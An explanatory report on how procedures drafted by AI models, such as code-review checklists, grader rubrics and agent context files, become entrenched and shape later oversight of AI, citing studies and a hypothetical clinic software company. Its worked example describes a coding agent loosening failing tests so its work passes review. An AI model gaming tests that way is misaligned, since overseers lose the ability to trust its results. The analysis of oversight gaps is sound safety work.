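# How AI-suggested practices become procedures that shape the oversight of later AI

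## What an AI-suggested procedure is and how it can affect oversight

An AI-suggested procedure is a rule, checklist, convention, prompt or scoring guide whose substance came from an AI model and which an organization then adopted. Most are ordinary paperwork, but some set out how people check the work of AI systems, and these can stay in force long enough to apply to systems that did not exist when the procedures were drafted.

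Most of the examples come from software, so some terms need defining first. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and can answer questions, draft documents and write code. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it open and edit files, run programs and check the results, and it continues until it finishes the task or gives up. Many coding agents begin each job with a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which holds a project's standing instructions. In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it is added to the main code. The reviewer may now be another model, as in the Linux kernel project, where developers have written review guides with AI help. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a piece of work. A grader is the person or model that applies the rubric, and a model grader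 is a language model in that role.

Oversight means the checks people use to find out what an AI system does and to correct, restrict or refuse it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more narrowly as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. The paper measures the success of oversight by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. It describes monitoring as observation against benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms. An AI model can now write such benchmarks.

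### From a suggestion to a standard

Take an invented company that sells appointment software to clinics. Its code-review checklist goes through five steps.

1. A model suggests. An engineer asks a language model for a checklist for reviewing code changes and gets fourteen items. One requires that all automated tests pass (a test is a small program that runs part of the main code and compares the result with the right one). No item covers changes to the tests themselves.
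2. A person adopts. The engineer deletes two items that don't fit, rewords a third and saves the rest among the project's shared files. A manager reads it through and approves. Everything on the page is sensible, and neither of them thinks about what is missing from it.
3. The text becomes the default. The list now appears at the top of every proposed change. New staff learn reviewing from it, someone pastes it into the context file so that the company's coding agent will follow it too, and two other teams copy it. A year later the engineer has left and nobody remembers that a model wrote the draft.
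4. The company enforces the default. It sets its software to block any change with an unticked box. For minor changes, a model grader does the ticking.
5. The company judges its next system by the text. A stronger coding agent comes on the market. To decide whether it can work with less supervision, the company gives it fifty old tasks and scores the results against the checklist. On six of them the agent cannot repair the fault, so it loosens the failing test until the test passes. All six get full marks.

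The missing item is an omission, meaning a requirement that a procedure should contain but does not. It did little harm while the authors were colleagues who rarely tampered with tests. It becomes serious when the author is a system that does tamper with them, and the company now relies on the list to find out whether the system takes such shortcuts.

No known study has followed a single procedure through all five steps. The evidence covers separate links, and some of it comes from related subjects. The last link has an analogy in regulation. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes how the European bodies responsible for writing technical standards for high-risk AI missed their August 2025 deadline. Providers have meanwhile been deciding for themselves what compliance means, and courts and regulators tend to use the providers' internal documents as the standard when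 something goes wrong. The case shows how a text can become the standard simply because no other exists, but it is not evidence about the quality of a model's drafts, because companies wrote these documents.

The default can also form without anyone writing a rule. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) considers panels that screen ideas and, over time, settle on shared criteria for what looks promising. A model trained on such a panel's past decisions learns those criteria and applies them at scale, although nobody has stated or endorsed them. This argument is theoretical, but the checklist could have a similar history, because the engineer endorsed each line without endorsing the whole list as a complete account of a good review.

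### Why this differs from trusting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation even when it is wrong and contrary evidence is available. Jemielniak, in *The Optimization Trap*, treats it as one of several ways in which AI can worsen organizations' decisions even as their predictions improve. *Innovating with Generative AI* reports a field experiment by Lane and colleagues that suggests how this bias works. Evaluators received pass-or-fail recommendations from an AI, some with a written rationale. The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI, especially when it recommended rejection, but no better at telling its good judgments from its bad ones. The evaluators also engaged less with the submissions themselves.

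Automation bias may well play a part when the engineer accepts the draft. Once the draft becomes a checklist, any gap in it remains in every later case, whereas a wrong answer to a single question affects only one.

Giving reviewers the same list also undoes much of the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a certain kind of fault three times in ten. If reviewers work independently, the chance that all *n* of them overlook it is 0.3 to the power *n*, which is 9% for two reviewers and under 3% for three. But if they all use the same list, it has no item for that fault, and they don't look beyond it, they will all miss the fault every time, however many of them there are. Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes, and an organization can measure where.

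If the company replaces its language model with a better one, the old model's bad answers stop, but the checklist remains. Jemielniak notes that consistency is not the same as correctness, and that outputs built into an organization's routines can become defaults that are hard to contest. He adds that professionals often push back or quietly work around such defaults. His article is conceptual and presents no new data, so it gives a reason to expect the problem but no estimate of how common it is.

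### Routines and the competency trap

In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) reviewed research on how organizations learn from experience and concluded that organizations turn inferences from the past into routines. Routines here include rules, procedures, conventions and technologies, as well as the beliefs that support them. They survive when staff leave and pass on "the lessons, but not the history", so a newcomer learns a rule without learning what prompted it.

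When a model suggests a checklist, there may have been no accident that prompted it. The items derive from the model's training text, but they look exactly like items that someone added after something went wrong. Levitt and March also warned that when organizations borrow lessons from others and the underlying experiences are not independent, people overestimate how much experience supports a rule, and some of what they hear repeats what they already knew. If five companies ask the same model for a review checklist and then compare their lists, their agreement is weak evidence that the list is good.

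The same review describes the competency trap, in which good results with an inferior procedure keep an organization from practising a better one enough to benefit from it. In a made-up example, reviewers at the clinic company can catch at most 60 of every 100 faults with the old checklist, and after two years of practice they catch 58. With a better list they could catch 80, but in the first month they catch only 50 because they are still learning to use it. The old list looks better on that month's results, so the team goes back to it, gets a little faster with it, and never learns how many faults the new one could help them catch.

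According to Levitt and March, a competency trap is less likely to persist when the alternative procedure is much better or when people learn it quickly. The trap does the most harm where newer procedures tend to improve on older ones, as is usually true of a developing technology. It can lead to lock-in, where a procedure stays in use because replacing it is harder than keeping it, regardless of its merit.

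Routines are less rigid than this suggests. *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003) distinguishes two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the general pattern people have in mind when they say "how we do reviews". The performative aspect is what particular people do on particular days. People use the pattern to guide and justify their actions, and those actions maintain or alter the pattern. A written checklist is separate from both aspects, an artifact that managers use to try to steer them. On this view, if a checklist omits the tests, the omission need not last, because a reviewer who always looks at them anyway may start a habit that spreads.

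This kind of repair depends on people being free to vary what they do. When software blocks every change with an unticked box, people can still do more than the list requires, but a model grader working only from the text has no habits of its own to add. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) calls the resulting problem a boundary gap. Procedures state what to do in the intended case but rarely record the cases where the same action failed. Its example is a rule that staff should empathize with an upset customer before discussing a solution, with no record of the customer who only wanted a refund figure and grew angrier with each kind word. A new employee might hear that story from a colleague, but a model has to guess the exception.

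### Four ways a procedure constrains oversight

A procedure can affect what reviewers look at, what counts as a pass, what evidence the organization keeps and who may object.

In experimental work from 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that operators with an automated aid sometimes acted on its wrong advice and sometimes failed to notice problems it had not flagged. Jemielniak reads this as a shift in attention, with people less alert to anything outside the system's frame. A checklist is a much simpler aid, so the result may not fully apply to it. When a checklist omits a check, the concern is that people will miss the problems that check would have caught.

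The criterion for passing a check is usually a proxy for what people want. "All tests pass" is a proxy for "the software works", but if an agent edits the tests, they can pass even when the software doesn't work. Obermeyer and colleagues documented a more serious case in 2019, which Jemielniak retells. A widely used algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs while performing well on the measure its designers had set.

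Evidence is easy to overlook because people rarely notice a missing record until they need it. Levitt and March observed that an accounting system affects both how an organization records its history and what that history becomes. If the clinic company stores the ticked boxes but deletes the log of the agent's commands, a later investigator can confirm that someone ticked every box but can learn little else. This may be the hardest of the four constraints to repair afterwards, because a new checklist can widen what reviewers look at later but can't recover deleted logs.

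A reviewer at the company may have a worry that the software has no box for, and the change goes through unless the reviewer is willing to make a fuss. Gaube and colleagues point out that intervening requires both the ability to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. They warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when people have the responsibility without that power. Scores make objecting harder still. Jemielniak argues that a number looks like a measurement, and people dispute measurements less readily than arguments.

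### The case for written criteria

Reviewers without a written checklist still have criteria in mind, but these differ from one reviewer to the next, and an author whose work fails can't easily find out why. A written checklist lets outsiders dispute a specific item. It also saves effort. *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, by Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, traces this idea to mid-twentieth-century economists and organization theorists, including Herbert Simon, who held that routines save time and attention. Richard Cyert and James March added that stable operating procedures help firms cope with uncertainty.

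The lack of a standard can do great harm. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims for fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, disproportionately those of parents with immigrant backgrounds. No published standard defined an acceptable error rate or adequate human review, so, according to Just Security, nothing external forced a correction before the harm built up. Even a mediocre checklist that set a maximum error rate might have served those families better than none.

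Some constraints are worth having. A rule that nobody may approve their own change rightly restricts everyone, including a coding agent, and a model may well propose that rule to a team that had never thought of it. Without a model's help, the engineer at the clinic company might have written only four items, or none at all.

These are good arguments for having written criteria, whoever drafts them, but they don't settle whether criteria written by a model are fit for judging other models. Just Security proposes testing an AI regulation by whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. This test carries over quite well to companies. A company can ask whether an AI system could fail its checklist on grounds that people arrived at independently, such as from an incident or a user's complaint.

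### The broader argument

The worry about procedures is part of a larger one about whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and trouble in one system spreads to the others. Ordinary incentives to use a cheaper or better tool are enough to cause this, even if no AI schemes. In the paper's account of the state, politicians formally keep the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, and any human review may itself "depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". The clinic company's manager follows the same pattern on a small scale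 when signing off on a checklist that a model wrote and a model applies. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also mentions AI models evaluating the safety of other models as a possible source of new feedback loops. Both works reason about what could happen, and neither measured what procedures do inside firms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out conflict, resistance and people's capacity to notice what is happening to them. That objection has some force inside a company, since an outage, an angry clinic or a stubborn reviewer can each get a bad checklist changed. But somebody first has to connect the failure to something the checklist says or omits, which is a good deal easier if they know where the text came from.

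## Tracing how a model's suggestion became a rule

The engineer at the clinic company could have written a checklist from memory. Asking a model for one took a minute, and editing the draft was then easier than starting from scratch. Anyone who later traces such a text needs to know why people accept drafts, partly because some of the reasons also make people's accounts of what happened unreliable.

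### Why people adopt a model's draft

People tend to stay close to their starting point, such as a draft they are editing. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people writing with an assistant whose suggestions appear at the cursor. The writers shifted from retrieving ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on the assistant's. The engineer did much the same, judging fourteen items without having to think of others.

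A laboratory result suggests why the fifteenth item is so easy to miss. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs and in 0.3% of trials where it matched. Judging faces quickly is very different from drafting a checklist. But if disagreement is what makes people reconsider, nothing prompts them to reconsider a checklist when the engineer and the model have left out the same item.

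*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two large experiments on writing assistants. In the first, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,485 people to write a short essay on standardized testing. Some wrote unaided, while others saw phrases of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour such tests. Those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. This held even for the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions, and reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, with 1,097 people and GPT-4, the researchers measured opinions on four other topics weeks beforehand and found the same kind of shift. Warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete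 may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. An earlier study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), had found a similar effect on what people wrote and thought about social media.

The researchers built the bias in on purpose, chose contested public questions and measured only short-term effects, so the half-point shift can't be used to estimate how much a draft influences an engineer. For tracing, it matters more that most participants denied being influenced. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. The engineer could likewise have listed whatever came to mind before seeing the model's list, then compared the two.

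Fluent text also looks as though someone has already checked it. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers of academic papers long took clear prose as a sign of clear thought. That did little harm when good prose was hard to produce, but AI has made it easy. He offers no measurements, but *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a case consistent with his argument. A model's review of a set of assigned papers seemed competent at first, but it left out eleven of them, which only someone who knew the field could spot. An omission from a checklist is even harder to notice, because there is no list of assigned items to compare it with.

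The third cause, scarce review time, is the best measured. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the researchers' main estimate, a developer's own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5.

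The company's total number of pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1 while its pool of reviewers increased by a factor of 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a review that included a comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

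The careful before-and-after comparison covers only output. The review figures are a simple time series from one company that was unusually keen on AI, where developers chose when to start using it. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise either. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though many defects never lead to a reversal. Reviewers had less time for all changes and were not especially lenient with AI-written ones, which drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month.

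The study did not look separately at changes to checklists or context files. But teams often store these with their code, so edits to them go through the same review queue and may also be approved without comment.

### Influence on wording

Most of the evidence that AI is changing organizations' norms concerns how they write. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of text that models had written or substantially modified. By September 2024, that share had reached up to 24% in corporate press releases, depending on the distributor, and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. In job postings, it was just under 10% for small firms by October 2023, and 3% to 4% for firms of all sizes. The same method attributed 2% to 3% of press-release text to AI before ChatGPT existed, which gives an idea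 of its error.

Growth had flattened by 2024 in that study, perhaps because adoption had slowed or because newer models' text was harder to recognize. More recent figures for the web show continued growth. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to August 2026 and estimated that about 24% of pages now contain text that a model wrote or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Both findings can be right, because Liang and colleagues measured new documents, whereas the share among all existing pages can keep rising even if the share among new ones stays level. Visokay and colleagues also note that the web is a main source of training text, so earlier models increasingly shape the conventions of later ones. If a company asks a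 newer model to check an old checklist, the model may have learned from similar texts.

Evidence from governments that write rules is weaker. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran a commercial AI-text detector over 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. The American documents closest to rule-making, AI-related entries in the Federal Register, showed none. Among the Chinese sources, one of the strongest signals came from the internet regulator that writes many of the country's rules for generative AI, where the detector attributed an average of 13% of each document to AI. Even there, the result doesn't show whether officials asked a model what to require or only asked it to tidy their writing.

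Public code offers a more precise measure of convention. Programmers must choose how to write names, for example `max_length` (snake case) or `maxLength` (camel case). *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,074 code repositories linked to research papers. The share of Python function names in snake case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. The language models tested in the study also favoured snake case, but some naming trends had begun before such models were common.

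In *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) asked whether projects are becoming more alike. They described each project's names with 27 features, such as average length, and measured the distance between every pair of projects created in the same quarter. In Python, the average distance fell by 19.7% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Projects whose change logs mentioned an AI tool had longer function names than other projects (in Python, an average of 16.0 characters versus 13.7). They also made more use of the naming style already common in their language, such as snake case in Python and camel case in Java.

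These comparisons are observational, and a change log that mentions an AI tool doesn't prove that the tool wrote the code. Still, the result suggests that models strengthen existing conventions more than they introduce new ones. Local habits also remained visible. In five of the six programming languages, developers who had worked together or had collaborators in common still named things more alike than strangers did. If the same pattern holds for checklists, the risk is that a model's draft would include what most teams already check and omit what a particular team needs.

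### Influence on rules

A preference for underscores in names becomes a rule when someone writes it into a style guide or sets a program to reject names without them. More generally, a model influences a rule when its suggestion changes what a procedure requires or allows, but not when it only improves the wording.

The two kinds of influence, on wording and on substance, can occur separately. If the engineer had thought of all fourteen items and asked a model only to improve the English, the page would read like AI text although its substance came from a person. If the engineer had read the model's list and retyped its ideas from memory, the page would read like a person's writing although its substance came from the model. A light edit can also change a rule by accident. For example, if a model changes "reviewers must run the tests" to "reviewers should run the tests", the check becomes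 optional.

Field studies give more direct evidence about rules than text counts do. For *Enacting Large Language Models at Work*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Klenk (2026) shadowed seven office workers at a small German electronics manufacturer. He did this in two rounds between June and August 2025, for fourteen hours in total, and then interviewed them. By the second round, their prompts had become more structured, and some were ready-made. A salesperson kept standard prompts in a note-taking app, and a colleague had given a marketing employee a cheat sheet of prompts. One worker had added a written explanation to a regular data report, a step that used to take too long. One person in sales now did research that trainees and temporary staff used to share.

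This is how a personal trick starts to become a team's way of working. Fewer people also handle each task, so there are fewer chances for someone else to notice an error. One participant warned of "swallowing" results without checking them. But Klenk studied only seven people at one firm, so the findings can't show how common any of this is, and the participants described work before AI from memory. Klenk saw mostly personal habits, which people could still drop. Several workers took tasks back from the AI when the results disappointed them.

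Local government in Washington State offers a clearer example of models drafting official texts. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes thousands of pages of chat logs, mostly from Bellingham and Everett, that two news organizations obtained through public records requests. Staff had asked for policy documents, matrices (rubrics) to evaluate contracts, and updates to the cities' long-term development plans. When an Everett police officer asked for a social media policy for a crime analyst, the chatbot cited a state law that does not exist.

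Everett's city council later approved plan updates that included large paragraphs of the chatbot's output. Staff had caught repeated mistakes, and the published plan does not appear to contain factual errors. The mayor said she wasn't worried because so many people go over the document. Her argument is reasonable for a development plan, but a checklist for code review may have only one or two readers before it takes effect. The logs are good evidence that suggestions become adopted text, but they don't show what happens when an organization enforces such a text or uses it to judge an AI system.

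### Tracing a procedure to its source

If the clinic company wants to know where its checklist came from, it should first list every text that governs how people or software check AI work. This includes texts that don't look like procedures, such as context files, prompts for model graders, settings that block a change, and prompts saved on employees' own computers. The company should note where each text applies and which copies exist. Otherwise, the lists of the two teams that copied the checklist will look like independent confirmation of it. The company should start with texts that let software approve or block a change without a person, because no reviewer is there to catch what those texts leave out.

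The next source to check is the version history. Software teams usually keep their files in a system such as Git, which stores each saved change with a date, a name and a short message. The useful version is the earliest one in the earliest copy, along with the comments people made when they approved it. If someone added a single item the day after an outage and linked the incident report, the reason for that item is known. If someone added fourteen items at once, the items may have come from a model, an old document or a previous employer. The person recorded as saving a text may not have written it. The dates can also be unreliable because, as Tamura and Tsugawa point out, people can set them arbitrarily.

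The third step is to ask the authors, including those who have left. Questions of fact work better than questions about influence, because many of the participants Dolan describes denied having been influenced. The company can ask which tool the engineer used, whether the conversation still exists, and which items the engineer had in mind before opening the chat. It should ask soon, before people forget. When Sanford asked Everett's mayor about a letter to a member of Congress that ChatGPT had written in full, the mayor could not remember whether her staff had told her ChatGPT wrote it.

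Chat logs can show where a procedure's wording came from when people don't remember. An investigator who knows the dates from the version history can search the logs for distinctive phrases and compare the model's answer with the adopted text line by line. In one Bellingham letter, about half the sentences fully or partly matched the chatbot's output. The prompt is often more informative than the answer. If the engineer asked for a list for "reviewing code changes" and never mentioned that an AI might write some of them, it is much easier to understand why the list has no check for altered tests.

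Logs have gaps, however. Bellingham's mayor had used chatbots without logging in, so the service saved nothing. A missing log is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text. A log on the same topic as the text is also weak evidence that the model wrote it, because one speech for Everett's mayor was only vaguely similar to the version a staff member had asked ChatGPT to write. City employees had also used the same accounts for job applications and for advice about colleagues' difficulties, so a company will get more cooperation if it asks only for the conversation about the checklist.

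Finally, the company writes down what it found in a provenance record, a short note kept with the procedure. For the checklist it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Procedure and copies | Code-review checklist; also in the context file and in two other teams' folders |
| Source of the draft | A language model, version unknown |
| Prompt | Unknown; the engineer's account no longer exists |
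| Changes by people | The engineer deleted two items and reworded a third |
| Approver | The engineering manager, first version only |
| Reasons for items | No incident or complaint found for any of the fourteen |
| Basis for this record | The former engineer's recollection and the first saved version |

The "unknown" entries are worth keeping because, if the company leaves them blank, later readers will probably assume that a person wrote the list from experience. The row on reasons may be the most useful to whoever revises the checklist, because it shows which items have no known reason and which they should therefore test before relying on them.

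### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

Recording where a text came from takes much less work when someone proposes it than it does later. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* are a good model. They apply when a tool, rather than one of the people signing off on a contribution, created a meaningful amount of its content. Contributors should be open about where that content came from, for example by naming the tools, giving the prompts (or a summary if the session was long), marking the affected portions and explaining how they tested the result. They must also understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Maintainers, the people responsible for each part of the kernel, may treat the contribution like any other, ask for extra testing or reject it.

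These guidelines don't specifically ask for the model's version. *README*, a patch by the kernel developer Sasha Levin that followed the project's 2025 Maintainers Summit, proposed a fixed line that begins "Assisted-by" and gives the name of the tool and the exact model version. It also forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the work. The person who adds that line takes full responsibility for the contribution. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, asked for the material to go into a separate file and then accepted it.

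A company that copies these rules for its own procedures would need to fill several gaps. The rules cover contributions to the kernel, so they wouldn't apply to a reviewer's private prompt or a checklist on an internal website. They also exempt small corrections of spelling and grammar, including rephrasing. That exemption is sensible for a description of a code change, but it is risky for a procedure because softening one verb can remove a requirement. Someone who types out a chatbot's idea themselves might reasonably conclude that they have nothing to disclose. Contributors also use the sign-off to certify only their rights and responsibility, whereas a procedure needs to name someone who judged the rule to be a good one as well.

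Most of the disclosure details are suggestions, and the system depends on contributors' honesty. In July 2024, Everett told employees to label AI-generated material that they released to the public for policy decisions, but Sanford found several unlabelled examples from after that date. None of the records from any city carried a disclosure. A company can improve on this by making the source of the draft a required field, with "no model used" as one of the answers. Contributors would then have to make a false statement to leave out a model's role, and couldn't do so by oversight.

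### Why text detectors can't do this job

Running every procedure through an AI-text detector would be quicker. Suppose a company has 200 procedures and models drafted 60 of them. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-drafted texts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other texts it flags. The table compares a fairly good detector with a poor one, using hypothetical rates.

| | 80% sensitivity, 5% false alarms | 40% sensitivity, 10% false alarms |
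|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted procedures it finds, of 60 | 48 | 24 |
| AI-drafted procedures it misses | 12 | 36 |
| Other procedures it wrongly flags, of 140 | 7 | 14 |
| Share of its flags that are wrong | 13% | 37% |
| AI-drafted share of the procedures it clears | 8% | 22% |

The second column is a plausible result for short checklists, which give a detector little text to analyze. Any given procedure had a 30% chance of being AI-drafted before the test and still has a 22% chance if the poor detector clears it, so the company has learned very little. The company would also wrongly tell the owners of 14 procedures that a model had drafted their work.

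Real detectors vary about this much. One that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the AI-written texts in a non-English benchmark. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and a checklist of fourteen short lines may barely exceed that. Atkinson and O'Bryan call detectors brittle because paraphrasing or an unfamiliar kind of document can make them fail, and they advise against confident claims about single documents.

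The same tools can still produce sound estimates for large collections, because known errors cancel out in a total. If *q* is the share of texts that a detector flags, *s* its sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate, the true share *p* is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The good detector flags 55 of the 200 procedures, or 27.5%, which gives (0.275 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.30. The poor one flags 38, or 19%, which gives (0.19 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.30. Both give the correct 30% if the company knows their error rates, but neither can identify which 60 procedures make up that 30%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate correction that lets the error rates vary by language, type of site and length of text.

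Even a perfect detector could identify only AI wording, so it would flag a list that a person devised and a model polished, and miss one that a model devised and a person rewrote. It also couldn't show what the prompt was or who approved the list. A company with a good detector can reasonably use its 55 flags only to decide which authors to ask first.

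## Testing AI-written coding conventions and agent instructions

The clinic company can find out whether a rule helps by trying to work without it. Knowing the rule's origin isn't enough, since a rule with no known reason may still be good and one that someone wrote after a serious outage may do nothing. Context files are a good place to start because researchers can give an agent the same task with and without the file, which is much harder to do with a human reviewer.

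### How a context file works

Several coding agents come with an initialization command, often called `/init`. When a developer runs it, the agent reads the repository (the project's folder of code and documents) and writes a file such as AGENTS.md. The agent's maker supplies the prompt for this command and so influences the files of many unrelated projects. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and Qwen Code are prompted to include an overview of the code. Anthropic's Claude Code is prompted to include only a high-level overview and not to list parts that are easy to find.

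At the start of each later session, the agent's software gives the model this text along with the user's request. Nothing forces the model to comply, but it often does. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) found that after one project added an indentation rule, the share of the agent's new lines that broke the rule fell from 61% to 11%.

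*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 versions of context files with 6,541 changes that agents made under them. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never. A company therefore can't assume that a rule has any effect just because it is in the file.

Agents can also follow instruction files too closely. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 projects in which the context file specified an outdated convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices, even when they noticed the conflict. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's own instructions giving the existing code precedence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and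 the test pass rate rose from 89.4% to 100%. That sentence is useful when the file is out of date, but it would be a mistake for a team whose new security rule conflicts with most of its existing code.

### From advice to a blocked merge

Suppose the clinic company's context file includes an instruction never to write patients' names to a log, and the agent sometimes does it anyway. An engineer asks the agent to write a rule for a linter, a program that scans code for forbidden patterns without running it. At first the linter only prints a warning. Later the company adds it to the automatic checks on every proposed change, and finally makes the check compulsory, so nobody can merge a change that fails. The rule now applies to people as well as agents, including any agent the company buys next year.

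Software checks can make agents follow written rules more often. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that learns rules from a user's corrections. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 violated the user's preferences in 84.7% of cases when it received the relevant rules as text, and in 68.8% when software also checked its work and had it repair violations. *ContextCov* (2026) automates the creation of such checks by splitting a context file into separate rules and having a language model turn them into executable code. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues compared the source code of eight coding agents across three months and found that developers were also moving behavioural rules out of prompts and into configuration.

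A rule's meaning can change when it is turned into an automated check. A linter can't recognize every patient's name, so an engineer enforcing a rule against logging them may settle for blocking any variable called `patient_name` in a logging command. If an agent calls the variable `p`, its code will pass the check, and a reviewer may believe that the code obeys the original rule.

### What the files contain

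Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 public repositories and labelled a random sample of 332 by hand. A file could have several labels.

| Subject | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process, including version control | 65.1% |
| Building and running the software | 63.0% |
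| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

Given the sample size, the true figure for security could be about four percentage points higher or lower. The study had no category for code review, so it can't show how often the files address it. Guidance on pull requests counted as development process. About a quarter of files gave the agent a role, such as reviewer. A project without security instructions in its context file may still have them elsewhere, but the agent won't load them automatically.

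Later edits mostly add to these files. Of 100 that the researchers examined, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any. Projects also keep several files for different agents, and these can conflict. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections and found divergent guidance in 16.1%. In one location-tracking app, AGENTS.md specifies a tool called Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md requires a different one, Biome.

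Neither survey separated files drafted by models from those written by people. But Shanto and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini generate context files and compared 278 sections with what the developers had written. The model captured the developers' full intent in 19.4% of sections, captured part of it in 61.2%, and left out the remaining 19.4%. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and current ones probably do better. The partial matches are more troubling than the missing sections because they are harder to spot.

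### The ETH Zurich study

Gloaguen and colleagues, a team led from ETH Zurich, tested whether context files help agents complete real programming tasks. Their first set of tasks was SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark of 300 issues from 11 popular Python projects, none of which had a context file. For the second set, they found 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added context files, and turned 138 past changes to those projects into tasks. An AI agent wrote the task descriptions and the tests, which the researchers reviewed. They loosened the tests for 25 tasks because the tests accepted too narrow a range of answers.

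Four agents tried every task once without a context file and once with a file from the agent's own initialization command. On the 138 tasks, they also tried with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded only if the resulting code passed every test. These are the success rates on the 138 tasks:

| Model (agent) | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Code) | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
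| GPT-5.2 (Codex) | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini (Codex) | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder (Qwen Code) | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

On average, model-written files lowered the success rate by about 2 percentage points on these tasks (p = 0.37) and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the files had no effect, so chance could easily explain both results. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 points compared with no file, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.21).

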